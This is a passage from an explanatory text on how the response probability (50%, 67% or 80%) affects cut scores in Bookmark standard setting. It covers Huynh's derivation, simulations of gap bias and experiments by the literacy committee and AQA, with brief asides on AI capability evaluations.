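Steeper items give more information about ability, and each item gives the most about test-takers who have a 50% chance of success on it. An item reveals little about someone who is almost certain to pass or fail it.

Huynh divided this information between the two possible answers in proportion to their probabilities. The correct answer's share is P times the total, and the incorrect answer's share is (1 − P) times the total:

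correct: a²P²(1 − P)

incorrect: a²P(1 − P)²

The two shares add up to I. To find where the correct answer's share is greatest, differentiate it with respect to P and leave out the constant a²:

2P − 3P² = P(2 − 3P)

This is positive when P is below two thirds and negative above it, so the share peaks at P = 2/3. Since P always rises with ability, the peak falls at a single point on the ability scale, and Huynh placed the item there.

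Guessing raises the answer. If a test-taker who knows nothing still succeeds with probability c, the information in the three-parameter model is

I = a² × ((1 − P)/P) × ((P − c)/(1 − c))²

Multiplying by P cancels the P in the denominator. Apart from constants, the correct answer's share is then (1 − P)(P − c)², and its derivative is

(P − c)(2 + c − 3P)

For P above c, this is zero only at P = (c + 2)/3. A multiple-choice question with four equally tempting options has c = 0.25, which gives 75%, close to the 74% that the school assessment adopted. The Bookmark method's developers, who left guessing out when they placed items, cited Huynh's work to support two thirds. According to Lin, they reasoned that a test-taker can be expected to have the skills needed for a correct response at the point where that response is most informative.

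Kolstad objects that an item's total information peaks where the chance of success is 50%, so the case for two thirds depends on ignoring incorrect answers. The same method applied to the information from incorrect answers would place the item where the chance of success is only one third. A scale meant to describe what people can and cannot do should arguably take account of both kinds of answer.

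The peak at two thirds is also shallow. The correct answer's share is 0.148a² at two thirds, 0.125a² at 50% and 0.128a² at 80%. RP50 and RP80 both keep about 85% of the maximum, so even someone who accepts the argument has only a mild reason to prefer 67% to either.

Baldwin argues that the formula behind the calculation is incorrect. In the relevant model, according to Baldwin, a correct response and an incorrect response each carry the same amount of information as the item overall.

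Calculus confirms this for the two-parameter model. Statisticians measure the information in an observed response by how sharply the logarithm of its probability curves as ability changes. For a correct response, the logarithm of P has slope a(1 − P), which falls at a rate of a²P(1 − P). For an incorrect response, the logarithm of 1 − P has slope −aP, which falls at the same rate. That rate is greatest at P = 1/2, so both responses are most informative there.

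Multiplying by P changes the measure to how much correct responses contribute to the average information before anyone has answered, which depends partly on how common those responses are. As ability rises above the item's difficulty, each correct response carries less information, but more people answer correctly. For a while the increase in correct responses outweighs the loss, so the peak moves up from one half to two thirds.

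Baldwin also argues that the whole approach of maximising information uses the wrong likelihood function. (A likelihood function gives the probability of the observed data at each possible ability.) Item information helps a test designer choose questions that measure ability precisely. Even with a correct formula, it would not determine how reliably someone must succeed to count as having mastered a task, which is what a judge placing a bookmark has to decide.

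### The case for each value

Without Huynh's argument, 67% has no special statistical status. Statistical considerations mostly favour 50%, partly because an item's location can be estimated more precisely at 50% than at 67% or 80%. For the credit card letter, the National Research Council committee calculated 95% confidence intervals of 245 to 248 at RP50, 262 to 266 at RP67 and 278 to 283 at RP80. These are narrow because the survey had estimated its items' properties very precisely, but the uncertainty rises with the RP and becomes very large at 90% or more.

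RP50 also avoids giving extra weight to an item's discrimination. At RP80, item A from the earlier example is located 2.77 above its difficulty and item B only 0.69 above, because success on item A is less closely related to the ability being measured. As Kolstad points out, a high RP therefore sets a stricter requirement on the items that measure the ability least well.

Kolstad considers avoiding this by adding the same amount to every item's difficulty instead of requiring the same chance of success on each. The items would then keep their RP50 order. But adding 0.7 to both difficulties would put A where a test-taker has a 59% chance of success and B where the chance is 80%, so judges could no longer apply one definition of "can do" throughout the booklet.

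Raising every item's location makes a population look less able, just as lowering everyone's score would. On the literacy survey's document scale, moving from RP50 to RP65 had the same effect as subtracting 17 to 20 points from every adult's score, depending on which items the analysts included. Kolstad knows of no testing programme that has openly lowered scores to get a higher RP, and doubts that any audience would accept it.

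The obvious objection to RP50 is that a 50% chance of success falls short of mastery. Robert Mislevy, one of the three researchers who had proposed the 80% threshold, later described a related paradox, that a person's answer to an item at their own level is the most informative about their ability but the hardest to predict. Many people also take 50% to be the success rate of a blind guess. The committee cites a 2004 study by Williams and Schulz in which judges found RP50 very difficult to interpret.

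Kolstad suggests a way to explain RP50 to them. Imagine a pupil who gets 15 questions right on a 29-question test. If those were the 15 easiest questions, the 15th easiest would be the hardest one the pupil got right. Kolstad analyzed three large surveys and found that the chance of success on such a question averages close to 50%. If the pupil failed that question but still got 15 right, the pupil must have answered at least one harder question correctly. So the failure does not mean that the pupil is below the level of that question.

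This is a good argument about overall ability, which most school tests are meant to measure, but it is less convincing when the particular task matters. A trainee pilot who can manage a difficult crosswind but fails half of all ordinary landings has not mastered landing, whatever their total score.

RP80 deals directly with that worry, because few people above an item's location will fail the item, but many people below the location will succeed. Kolstad describes a prose task with a location of 317 at RP80. Nearly half of all adults answered it correctly, but only a quarter scored above 317, and almost half of those who answered correctly scored below it. The wish for mastery is also not a reason to choose 80% in particular, because requiring 70%, 75% or 85% would satisfy it too and would put noticeably different numbers of adults in each level.

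RP67 is a compromise between RP50 and RP80. Two chances in three is easy to explain as comfortably "more likely than not", and the resulting locations are less uncertain than those at RP80. The committee recommended RP67 for these reasons, while noting that any RP is arbitrary. Kolstad, who prefers RP50, expects the technical objections to have little influence until someone finds an equally intuitive explanation for RP50.

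The three values make more sense as judgments about how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other. Suppose that wrongly calling someone able to do a task is k times as bad as wrongly calling them unable. If the person has probability P of success, the expected loss is k(1 − P) for saying "able" and P for saying "unable", so "able" is the better description when P is greater than k/(1 + k). RP50 is therefore appropriate if the two mistakes are equally bad, RP67 if a false claim of ability is about twice as bad, and RP80 if it is four times as bad. The calculation assumes a single attempt, which is often unrealistic for an AI system that can keep retrying.

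Kolstad suggests that an RP as low as 20% may be suitable if a government wants to find adults who need help with reading, because people below that line almost certainly cannot do the tasks. At RP20, 5% of adults fall in the lowest level, close to the 4% who failed every prose task they attempted.

The National Research Council committee recommends a high RP for licensing, where the public needs to be confident that a candidate has mastered the subject, and accepts a lower one when little depends on the result. This makes sense for reporting what people can do. Raising the RP is a less reliable way to make a Bookmark cut stricter, because a judge who fully adjusted to the higher RP would place the bookmark earlier in the booklet and recommend almost the same cut. If the cut rises, the judges have adjusted too little. A licensing board that wants more capable practitioners can describe a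 more capable borderline candidate in the performance level description, so that the judges can see what it wants.

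## Calculations and simulations of bias in the cut score

Even a judge who fully adjusts for the response probability will usually record somewhat different cuts at 50%, 67% and 80%, because of the gaps between items. Researchers have studied this error with calculations and simulations, where they can assume a judge who makes no mistakes and so separate errors in the procedure from errors in people's judgement.

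### Intended and recorded cuts

In 2006 the psychometrician Mark Reckase proposed a way to measure such errors. Reckase assumes that each judge has an intended cut, which is the ability of the borderline test-taker the judge has in mind. The method turns the judge's answers into an estimate of that ability, and the bias is the difference:

bias = estimated cut − intended cut

In a real panel, nobody can observe the cut score a judge intends. In a simulation, the researcher chooses that score, works out how a judge who intends it would respond to each item, applies the method's rules and compares the resulting cut score with the chosen one. Wyse argues that agreement among judges, their confidence and a similar result from a second method cannot replace this comparison.

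Reckase's first simulation examined one judge at a time under the Angoff and Bookmark methods, with items that followed the Rasch model or the three-parameter model. The Angoff judge was limited only by rounding each probability to two decimal places, while the Bookmark judge was limited by gaps between items. According to Wyse, the Angoff method generally recovered the intended cut more accurately, and the Bookmark method could be badly biased for some intended cuts. Ferrara, Perie and Johnson, in *Matching the Judgmental Task with Standard Setting Panelist Expertise*, cite this work among the evidence that Bookmark cuts may be lower than judges intend.

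### How a gap lowers the cut

In the five-item example, the items have RP67 locations of −0.29, 0.51, 1.11, 2.01 and 2.81. Suppose a judge intends a cut of 1.8 and knows exactly how a test-taker of that ability would perform. The chance of success is 80% on item 3 and 62% on item 4, so the judge correctly puts the bookmark between them. Under the common rule, the recorded cut is the location of item 3, which is 1.11, so the bias is −0.69. If abilities follow a standard normal distribution, about 13% of test-takers are above the recorded cut, but only 4% are above the intended one.

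Any intended cut from 1.11 up to 2.01 gives the same result, so three judges who make no errors and intend cuts of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 would all record 1.11. They would seem to agree perfectly, yet the panel's cut would be 0.39 below the average of their intended cuts. Adding more judges like them would not reduce the bias.

The size of the error also depends on the response probability and on the rule for turning a bookmark into a number. For the judge who intends 1.8, the results are:

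| RP | Last item before the bookmark | Bias | Midpoint of the gap | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.30 | −0.50 | 1.70 | −0.10 |
| 67% | 1.11 | −0.69 | 1.56 | −0.24 |
| 80% | 1.79 | −0.01 | 2.24 | +0.44 |

RP80 gives a cut score close to the intended one here only because item 3 happens to be located at 1.79 at that RP. If a judge intended a cut score of 1.3, RP50 would give exactly that and RP80 would give 1.19.

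The common rule can only round a faultless judge's cut down. A programme that instead uses the location of the first item after the bookmark rounds it up. At RP67, it would record 2.01 for the same judge, which is 0.21 too high. The downward bias therefore comes from the scoring rule, and a programme could remove much of it without changing what judges do.

The midpoint rule, which Reckase recommended, limits the error to half the width of the gap in either direction. If the intended cut is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap, the errors average to zero, and the root-mean-square error is half what it is under the common rule. The midpoint rule can still give a larger error in a particular case, as it does at RP80 in the table.

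Adding items near the cut also reduces the bias. Suppose the booklet had two extra items with difficulties of 0.7 and 1.0, whose locations at RP67 are 1.41 and 1.71. The judge would turn past both, and the common rule would record 1.71, which is 0.09 too low. Two extra items at the easy end of the booklet would make no difference. Organisers do not know where the judges will want the cut, so they must guess where to add items. A set of AI tasks with few near the capability trigger would be prone to the same bias.

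### Gaps in real booklets

Real booklets have much smaller gaps on average, but the average is a poor guide to the error. One US state used 35 multiple-choice items in its fifth-grade science booklet and 70 in its eleventh-grade reading booklet. At RP50, the gaps averaged 0.111 in science and 0.095 in reading, but the widest were 0.485 and 0.904, respectively.

An intended cut is more likely to fall in a wide gap than a narrow one, simply because a wide gap covers more of the scale. If the intended cut is equally likely to be anywhere between the easiest and hardest items, the expected shortfall under the common rule is

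Σg² / (2Σg)

where g is the width of each gap. Using the means and standard deviations of the gaps, this comes to a little over 0.11 for the science booklet and about 0.17 for the reading booklet. The reading booklet does worse although it has twice as many items, because its gaps vary more in width. The shortfall would be smaller in practice if judges wanted their cuts in the crowded part of the scale.

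Gaps of this size matter, but they cannot explain every low Bookmark cut. Ferrara and colleagues also cite Kentucky's low Bookmark cuts. In elementary reading, Kentucky's Bookmark and Jaeger-Mills cuts were about 1.2 standard deviations apart, if abilities are normally distributed. Even the widest gap in the reading booklet would not account for that much, so most of the disagreement probably had other causes.

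### Schulz's objection and Reckase's second simulation

The Angoff method has no comparable problem with gaps, because every item contributes to the cut. An Angoff judge who intended a cut of 1.8 would estimate the chances of success on the five items as 94%, 88%, 80%, 62% and 43%. These add up to an expected score of 3.67, which corresponds to an ability within 0.01 of 1.8. Even if the judge rounded every estimate to the nearest 10%, the cut would be 1.71.

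The psychometrician Matthew Schulz replied in 2006 that the first simulation had used the wrong error models. Real Angoff judges round their estimates, but they also pull them towards the middle of the probability scale, overestimating success on hard items and underestimating it on easy ones. A simulated judge who only rounds is therefore much more accurate than a real one.

This kind of error can shift an Angoff cut considerably. Suppose the judge who intends 1.8 moves every estimate one fifth of the way towards 50%. The expected score falls from 3.67 to 3.44, and the cut falls to 1.52, a bias of −0.28. A judge who intended −0.8 and made the same error would get −0.51, which is too high. The error pulls all cuts towards the ability at which a test-taker would score half marks, so a test with several performance levels would end up with its cuts too close together.

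In a second simulation, Reckase gave the Angoff judge errors of this kind and found that they affected the estimated cut score. Reckase called for more research with other models of judges' errors.

Reckase showed that gaps can bias a Bookmark cut even when the judge makes no mistakes. This follows from the scoring rule, and Schulz's objection does not affect it. But Schulz was right that the first simulation could not show which method comes closer to the intended cut in practice. The answer depends on how large Angoff judges' errors are compared with the gaps in a particular booklet, and on what mistakes Bookmark judges make.

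Wyse names judges' inconsistency as the second source of bias in Bookmark cuts, after gaps, and it may also lower the cuts. Suppose ten items should come before the bookmark, and for each one a judge has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that the borderline test-taker would fall short. If the errors are independent and the judge stops at the first "no", the chance of getting past all ten items is 60%. The judge stops too early 40% of the time but rarely goes too far, because that requires getting past all ten items and then making an error on the next one. Organisers often encourage judges to look a few items past their first choice before settling on it, which gives them a chance to notice that they stopped too early.

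Wyse extended Reckase's framework from individual judges to panels and applied it to the 2005 trial for the national assessment. The possible biases were smaller for panels than for individual judges, but they could still noticeably change the percentage of pupils above some of the panels' cut scores.

### Why two response probabilities rarely give the same cut

Gaps also explain why changing the response probability usually changes the cut, even when the judges are perfect. For two Rasch booklets to give exactly the same cut, one has to contain an item whose location at the first RP equals some item's location at the second. If the first of these items has difficulty b₁ and the second has difficulty b₂, this requires

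b₂ − b₁ = ln(RP₁/(1 − RP₁)) − ln(RP₂/(1 − RP₂))

An item's location is 0.708 higher at RP67 than at RP50. An item with a difficulty of 1.000 has a location of 1.708 at RP67, so a judge can reach the same cut at RP50 only if the booklet also has an item with a difficulty of 1.708. No two items in the five-item example are exactly 0.708 apart. A test designer could make the two RPs agree by spacing the items exactly that far apart, but a faultless judge's cut could then be almost 0.708 too low.

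In the state's science test, 14 judges used RP50 to set two cuts. If each judge's recorded cuts were exactly as intended, and the judge then tried to reproduce them at RP67 without making any mistakes, the panel's median for the lower cut would fall from 0.262 to 0.172. The share of pupils at or above it would rise by 6.6 percentage points, or by 8.0 points if the panel used the mean. The median for the upper cut would fall from 0.763 to 0.743, which would not change the percentage of pupils at or above it. Under the Rasch model, all pupils with the same number of correct answers get the same ability estimate, so a small change in the cut affects the percentage only if the cut crosses one of those estimates.

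For the reading test, the same calculation changes the share of pupils above the three cuts by between 0.2 and 2.0 percentage points. That test used the three-parameter model, so the gaps also change with the RP. For one of its 15 judges, the gap above the lowest cut was 0.004 at RP50. At RP67 the gap would have been 0.703, and that judge's cut would have fallen by 0.304.

All these cuts fall because of the order of the calculation, not because RP67 is higher than RP50. The calculation treats the first recorded cut as the judge's intention, so a second attempt can only match that cut or round it down. In the five-item example, a judge who intends 1.8 records 1.30 at RP50. Trying to reproduce 1.30 at RP67 gives 1.11. Returning to RP50 and trying to reproduce 1.11 gives 0.40 rather than the original 1.30, because each attempt rounds down again.

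A higher RP therefore does not systematically raise a faultless judge's cut. When real panels consistently set higher cuts at a higher RP, it is more likely because the judges did not fully adjust to the RP than because of gaps.

### How much judges vary

Testing programmes usually estimate the standard error of a cut score from how much the judges disagree. That estimate can be too small if judges at the same table influence one another, because judges who have persuaded each other provide less evidence than judges who reached the same position separately. Suppose 24 judges sit at four tables of six, and the correlation between the cuts of judges at the same table is 0.3. The standard error is then about 58% larger than it would be for 24 independent judges.

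Fitzpatrick (2017), in *Modeling Panelist Consistency in Bookmark Standard-Setting Studies*, used a Bayesian model to estimate variation within and between groups of judges. On simulated and real data, the model tended to give larger error estimates than the traditional calculations. In the simulation, its confidence intervals were also more likely to contain the true cut score. This suggests that boards have often received recommendations that looked more precise than they were. *Standard Errors for Performance Standards based on Bookmark Judgments* describes another option, extending the Rasch model to the judges so that analysts can estimate how severe each one is.

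How much the groups matter seems to vary. Li and Wu (2022), in *Application of the Bookmark method*, studied 12 Chinese mathematics teachers who worked in four groups of three, over three rounds, to set two cuts on a 40-item test for ninth-graders. For the lower cut, lasting differences between groups accounted for 7% of the estimated variance, and lasting differences between teachers within groups for 33%. Another 59% came from teachers changing their cuts differently from round to round, combined with unexplained error. For the upper cut, the estimated variance between groups was zero. But four small groups are too few to measure differences between groups well, so this is weak evidence against Fitzpatrick's concern.

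Li and Wu conclude that more judges or more rounds would reduce the standard error. More judges should help, but the case for more rounds is less convincing because the formula treats each round as a fresh sample of a judge's opinion. In later rounds, the judge has already placed a bookmark on the same items and heard what colleagues think.

Gaps between items can be a minor problem when there are plenty of items near the cut, as in the Chinese booklet. Around each of its two final cuts, neighbouring items differed in difficulty by only 0.03 or 0.04, or about half a point on the test's 100-point scale. The teachers' final choices for the lower cut ranged from 47.8 to 56.6 points, so disagreement between judges mattered far more than gaps on this test. In the five-item example, by contrast, a gap can produce a large error even when the judges appear to agree completely.

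Widening the confidence interval does not correct gap bias. For the three judges who all recorded 1.11, a standard error calculated only from their bookmarks would be zero. An analyst would have to look at the gap above the bookmark to see that their intended cuts could be anywhere up to 2.01.

### The assumptions behind these results

All the bias figures depend on the assumption that there is an intended cut to recover, although many specialists doubt that a test has a true cut score. Gregory Cizek defined standard setting as properly following a rational set of rules to produce a number that separates levels of performance. *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods*, a teaching text, points out that this definition does not require a "true" cut.

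Reckase's framework requires only that each judge have a definite cut in mind, not that the test have a true one. But a judge's beliefs may not imply a single cut. Suppose a judge thinks the borderline test-taker has an 80% chance of answering item 3 of the five-item booklet correctly and a 40% chance on item 4. Under the model, the first belief implies an ability of 1.79 and the second an ability of 0.89. The judge would still place the bookmark after item 3, which produces a cut of 1.11, but there is no single intended cut to compare it with.

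A judge could also clearly intend a cut score that differs from the one the policy requires. Reckase (2022), in *Theory of Standard Setting*, treats the judges' task as converting the policy that calls for a performance standard into a location on the score scale. A panel could recover every judge's intended cut perfectly and still put the boundary in the wrong place because the judges had misread the policy.

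The calculations also assume that the item response model is correct. In the five-item example, all items have a discrimination of 1. Suppose item 3 really has a discrimination of 0.4, but the analysts use the Rasch model. A test-taker with an ability of 1.8 then has only a 64% chance of success on item 3, so a faultless judge who intends a cut of 1.8 stops one item earlier, and the recorded cut is 0.51. The bias is −1.29, almost twice what the gap caused on its own. A simulation that generates and analyses its data with the same model would not reveal this error.

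## Experiments on whether judges can do the task

A faultless judge would place the bookmark earlier at a higher response probability (RP) and record almost the same cut. Researchers can test whether real judges do this by giving comparable groups the same items and performance level descriptions but different RPs, then comparing the cuts. If the cuts are far apart, at least one group has probably not recorded the cut it had in mind.

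### The literacy committee's experiment

The National Research Council committee ran this test at its July 2004 session. The organisers sorted the 42 judges by their jobs and the adults they worked with, then randomly assigned them to nine tables so that each had a similar mix. Three tables used RP50, three used RP67 and three used RP80. Each table worked through two of three booklets, which contained 39 prose items, 71 document items (such as forms and timetables) and 42 quantitative items.

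Richard Patz, one of the method's developers, led the training. The tables also had ten minutes of separate instruction on their own RP, which the organisers asked them not to discuss with other tables. According to the written instructions for RP80, the least literate adult who met a judge's standard would have a chance of success at or just above 80% on the items just before the bookmark, and just below 80% on the items just after it. The instructions for the other RPs differed only in the percentage.

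The committee analysed the 252 first-round bookmarks (42 judges, two booklets each, three levels per booklet), which judges had placed before discussing one another's choices. A regression that controlled for booklet and level gave a coefficient of −0.07 pages per percentage point of RP, so the RP80 judges placed their bookmarks about two pages earlier than the RP50 judges. The shift was in the right direction, but it was small and not quite statistically significant (p = .075).

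It was also much too small. The cut rose by 1.33 scale points for each percentage point of RP (p < .001), or about 40 points between RP50 and RP80. One unit of θ is about 55 points on the prose and document scales and 59 on the quantitative scale, so the cut rose by roughly 0.7 of a unit. The committee's separate results for each booklet and level give these differences between the average judge at RP50 and at RP80:

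| Booklet and level | Pages earlier at RP80 | Points higher at RP80 |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, basic | −0.7 | 45 |
| Prose, intermediate | 3.0 | 26 |
| Prose, advanced | 4.9 | 17 |
| Document, basic | 3.7 | 40 |
| Document, intermediate | 3.2 | 45 |
| Document, advanced | 5.4 | 29 |
| Quantitative, basic | −1.6 | 47 |
| Quantitative, intermediate | 0.7 | 48 |
| Quantitative, advanced | 0.3 | 63 |

At RP80, a bookmark on page 20 of the prose booklet gave a cut of 289. At RP50, page 26 gave 285 and page 29 gave 294, so a judge who intended a cut of 289 should have placed the bookmark seven or eight pages later. On the 14 prose pages where judges placed bookmarks at both RPs, the same page gave a cut 43 points higher on average at RP80 than at RP50. The judges' average prose cut was still 29 points higher at RP80, so they made roughly a third of the adjustment needed.

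The judges did worse on the quantitative items. A bookmark on page 39 of the quantitative booklet gave a cut score of 323 at RP50 and 389 at RP80, a difference of 66 points. The average advanced cut scores at RP50 and RP80 differed by 63 points, almost as much as if the judges had ignored the RP.

Gaps between items are too small to explain differences of this size. Between pages 5 and 40 of the prose booklet, neighbouring pages were only about 6 points apart on average at RP50.

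Differences between tables are a more serious complication, because the organisers assigned an RP to each table rather than to each judge. On the first day, one table at each RP worked on the quantitative booklet. For the basic level, the median bookmark was on page 11 at RP50, page 5 at RP67 and page 19 at RP80. The RP cannot explain why the RP67 table stopped earliest. Judges at a table had also discussed the items together before placing any bookmarks. The regression allowed for each judge making six judgements, but not for this shared discussion, so its p-values are probably too small. Even so, the average cut was higher at RP80 than at RP50 for all nine combinations of booklet and level.

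In a questionnaire afterwards, judges were asked whether they would have placed their bookmarks earlier or later under a different RP, and 27 of the 37 who answered gave the correct direction. Knowing how far to move a bookmark is much harder, because the distance depends on how quickly the chance of success falls from page to page.

*Developing Performance-Level Descriptions and Setting Cut Scores*, the chapter in which the committee interprets these results, similarly argues that a perfect adjustment would require judges to know beforehand how likely people at each level are to answer each item correctly. The committee was therefore not surprised that judges fell short. It thought it fairer to ask whether judges understand probability well enough to move their bookmarks at all when the instructions change, and found weak evidence that they do.

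That standard is reasonable for evaluating the judges but too low for evaluating the cut scores. The formula that converts a bookmark into a cut score assumes that the borderline test-taker has the stated chance of success on the items near the bookmark. If judges move their bookmarks only a third as far as a change in the RP requires, most of the effect of that change remains in the cut score.

### Other tests of consistency

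Williams and Schulz, whose judges found RP50 hard to interpret, also got higher cuts at RP67 than at RP50. In *The Choice of Response Probability in Bookmark Standard Setting*, Baldwin, Margolis and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned subject experts to RP67 or RP80. The two groups set substantially different cuts, although both values sound like reasonable definitions of "can do". The strangeness of RP50 could explain Williams and Schulz's result and part of the literacy committee's, but not this one. Baldwin and colleagues conclude that their result calls into question whether experts can make the consistent judgements that the method requires.

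Another way to test consistency is to keep the RP fixed and change the items. For example, the organisers could replace a long booklet with one in which every item is half a unit harder. A judge with a definite borderline test-taker in mind should place the bookmark earlier, because that test-taker can do fewer of the new items, and the cut should stay about the same. A judge who put the bookmark on the same page in both booklets would raise the cut by half a unit.

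In an experiment of this kind, *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments Made in Bookmark Standard Setting*, Clauser, Baldwin and colleagues (2017) found that booklets of different difficulty could lead to substantial, systematic differences in the cut. This is more awkward for the method than a failure to adjust to the RP, because a programme can keep the same RP indefinitely but cannot so easily keep the same booklet. Programmes often use an intact test form as the booklet, and any two forms may differ in difficulty. If judges respond partly to how far through the booklet they have read, the choice of form will influence the standard.

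Another possible explanation is that judges adjust their idea of the borderline test-taker to the items in front of them, picturing a more capable person after reading a harder set. In either case, the choice of items would influence the standard that the booklet is supposed to measure.

In *Evaluating the Bookmark Standard Setting Method* (2011), Davis-Becker, Buckendahl and Gerrow gave judges booklets with the items in random order. A very hard item could come before a very easy one, so usually no single page separated the items above the RP from those below it. A judge who followed the instructions literally would stop at the first item that was too hard, perhaps only a few pages in. Yet the cuts from the shuffled and correctly ordered booklets were quite similar, which led the researchers to question how some judges perceive the task.

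The similarity could mean that judges choose a place that feels about right, such as halfway through, and pay too little attention to the individual items. But it could also come from conscientious judges who saw that the order made no sense, estimated how many items the borderline test-taker would answer correctly, and put the bookmark after that many pages. This would be a sensible response to a confusing booklet, although it is closer to the Angoff method than to the Bookmark method. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the Bookmark method than those of Baldwin and Clauser and their colleagues, whose judges had booklets in the proper order.

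### What judges take 67% to mean

Experiments that compare two groups can show that judges are inconsistent, but not what chance of success they have in mind. *A Further Trial of a Bookmark Approach to Grading Objective Tests* (2011), which Dee Fowles wrote for the English exam board AQA in 2005, compared judges' bookmarks with real candidates' performance to try to find this out.

The trial used a science test on metals from the GCSE, the examination that most English pupils take at about 16. Pupils sit either a Foundation test, for the lower grades, or a Higher test. Fowles fitted the Rasch model to about 5,000 candidates' answers to each test and combined the items into one booklet, leaving out four shared items whose difficulty differed markedly between the two groups. For each grade, eight judges then marked the last item that a candidate who had just reached that grade would have at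 least a two-in-three chance of answering correctly.

AQA had already set the real grade boundaries statistically. Fowles could use them to work out how likely a candidate exactly on the boundary was to answer each judge's chosen item correctly. If the judges had applied the 67% standard to the same borderline candidates, these probabilities would all have been close to 67%.

| Grade and test | Lowest | Average | Highest |
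|---|---|---|---|
| F, Foundation | 55% | 71% | 81% |
| C, Foundation | 51% | 61% | 74% |
| C, Higher | 69% | 76% | 84% |
| A, Higher | 64% | 85% | 96% |

(Each judge placed one bookmark for grade C. It has two rows because the boundaries on the two tests corresponded to different abilities.)

At grade A, the average judge stopped at an item that a borderline candidate would answer correctly 85% of the time, well before the point where the chance drops to 67%. The panel's average boundary was therefore four marks lower than the real one. At the other grades it was within a mark or two, but individual judges' boundaries for the same grade differed by up to six marks, even after Fowles removed the highest and lowest judgements.

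Some judges were consistently stricter than others. One judge's four results range from 74% to 94%, and another's from 51% to 82%. AQA suggests that the judges did not agree on what a 67% chance of success meant. One judge wrote that it was difficult to imagine a borderline candidate having a 67% probability of success. Others thought the lowest grade was the hardest to judge, because pupils at that level often guess and have patchy knowledge.

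The figures fit that explanation but cannot confirm it, because a judge who pictures a weaker candidate than the one on AQA's boundary will also stop too early, even if they understand the 67% criterion perfectly. AQA acknowledges that its statistical boundaries may themselves have been wrong. The test was also not ideal for the Rasch model, which assumes that items are independent. Some questions asked pupils to match four words to four places, so anyone who placed three correctly got the fourth by elimination.

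The trial does show that a panel's average can hide wide differences between judges. For grade F, the average of 71% was close to the target, but individual judges ranged from 55% to 81%. A programme that looked only at the final boundary might conclude that its judges had understood the instructions.

### Whether fixing the response probability helps

According to *Some Problems With the Analytical Argument in Support of RP67*, supporters of the method respond to these findings by recommending that everyone use an RP of 67%. A fixed RP could be useful even if the number were arbitrary, because judges who see only one RP cannot give inconsistent answers across different RPs.

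The literacy committee took this approach. At a second session in September 2004, all 30 judges used RP67 with items from a newer literacy assessment. Their nine median cuts differed from the RP67 cuts in July by between 0 and 21 points, and by about 7 on average. In July, by contrast, the average final cuts at RP50 and RP80 had been about 32 points apart. (The September judges were not entirely new. Six had been at the July session and returned as table leaders.)

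A fixed RP can make cuts more comparable, but panels using the same RP can still disagree. In July, two tables working on the quantitative booklet at RP67 had final medians of 216 and 271 for the basic level, and 347 and 410 for the advanced level.

A fixed RP also gives no evidence that judges are using the stated probability. Suppose a judge privately thinks that someone "can do" a task if they succeed q of the time, and applies that standard whatever the instructions say. If every item has a discrimination of 1 and gaps are negligible, the judge stops at an item whose difficulty is

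b = intended cut − ln(q/(1 − q))

The programme then converts the bookmark at the official RP:

recorded cut = b + ln(RP/(1 − RP))

The error is the difference between the two logarithms:

recorded cut − intended cut = ln(RP/(1 − RP)) − ln(q/(1 − q))

With an official RP of 67%, a judge who privately uses 80% will record a cut 0.68 too low, and one who privately uses 50% will record a cut 0.71 too high. If abilities follow a standard normal distribution and the intended cut is 1.11, the first judge's cut would pass 33% of test-takers instead of 13%. A panel of such judges could agree with one another and reproduce the same wrong cut every year.

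The error disappears if people's ordinary idea of being able to do something is a 67% chance of success. The method's developers recognised this possibility in 2001, when they proposed research on whether judges understand and use the RP, whether changing it changes the cut, and whether judges already have a conception of mastery that corresponds to some RP. The experiments show fairly clearly that changing the RP changes the cut. It is still unknown whether judges already have such a conception of mastery, and a programme that always uses RP67 depends on the answer.

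The developers had also argued that a judge's failure to understand the RP does not invalidate a cut, any more than a failure to understand item response theory invalidates someone's interpretation of a test score. The comparison is not convincing, because a statistician has already calculated the test score correctly, while the cut depends on the judge's own estimate of what a borderline test-taker can do. If that estimate does not refer to a 67% chance, the conversion starts from the wrong number.

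### Training, discussion and descriptions

Better training is a more promising response. The July judges had most of a morning's general instruction from one of the method's developers, but only ten minutes on their own RP. Nearly all were satisfied with the training, and 28 judges in September said they were very comfortable with the meaning of the bookmark placement. These self-reports don't measure understanding well, because a judge who has misunderstood what 67% means can still feel comfortable with it.

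AQA suggests giving judges concrete examples of a 67% success rate by showing them items from earlier tests on which borderline candidates succeeded about 67% of the time. It also suggests a different task. Analysts would list every possible boundary mark and, for each one, the item on which candidates with that mark have a success rate closest to 67%. Judges would then decide whether that item is too demanding, not demanding enough or about right for someone who has only just earned the grade. They would no longer have to find the 67% point themselves, but they would still have to judge whether a 67% chance of success on that item was appropriate. AQA did not test whether either change improves the cut scores.

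Discussion is a less convincing remedy. In the July experiment, the average difference between the RP50 and RP80 cuts fell only from about 40 points in the first round to about 32 in the last, after the judges had discussed their choices and seen the impact data. The final median cuts for the intermediate quantitative level were 284 at RP50, 307 at RP67 and 349 at RP80, which would have put 52%, 68% and 89% of adults below that level.

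Everyone at a table used the same RP, so nobody there could point out its effect. The same is true in an ordinary Bookmark session, where discussion can reveal that one judge is stricter than the rest but will not reveal an error they all share.

Agreement after discussion can therefore be misleading. The National Research Council committee measured agreement within each RP group with an intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement. After the final round in July, the values were between 0.91 and 0.97 for every booklet and RP. Some of this agreement is almost automatic, because the calculation includes all three levels and every judge puts "advanced" above "basic". The cuts still differed greatly between groups, despite the high agreement within each one.

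The July tables set different cuts even though they all used the same performance level descriptions. The descriptions referred to "dense" texts and "complex" arithmetic but did not specify how often a person at that level should succeed with them. A judge could match a description to the items without using any particular probability. That judge would choose the same page at RP50 and RP80, and the conversion would produce two different cuts.

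In the final version, the committee added a note to most of the skill descriptions that a person at that level would be likely to respond correctly two times out of three. The note helps readers interpret the levels and could also help future judges, although the committee added it after the bookmarks were in place.

The committee also compared its cuts with information from outside the test. For the basic level, it found the midpoint between the typical scores of adults with no high school education and those with some, and between those of adults who said they read badly and those who said they read well. The averages of these midpoints suggested cuts of 207 for prose, 205 for document and 210 for quantitative items. The July judges' final medians at RP67 were 211, 189 and 244.

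This comparison supports the prose cut but does not favour RP67. The RP50 medians of 205.5, 191 and 235 were slightly closer to the outside figures on all three scales. The committee chose the groups because they seemed plausible, and different groups would have supported different cuts.

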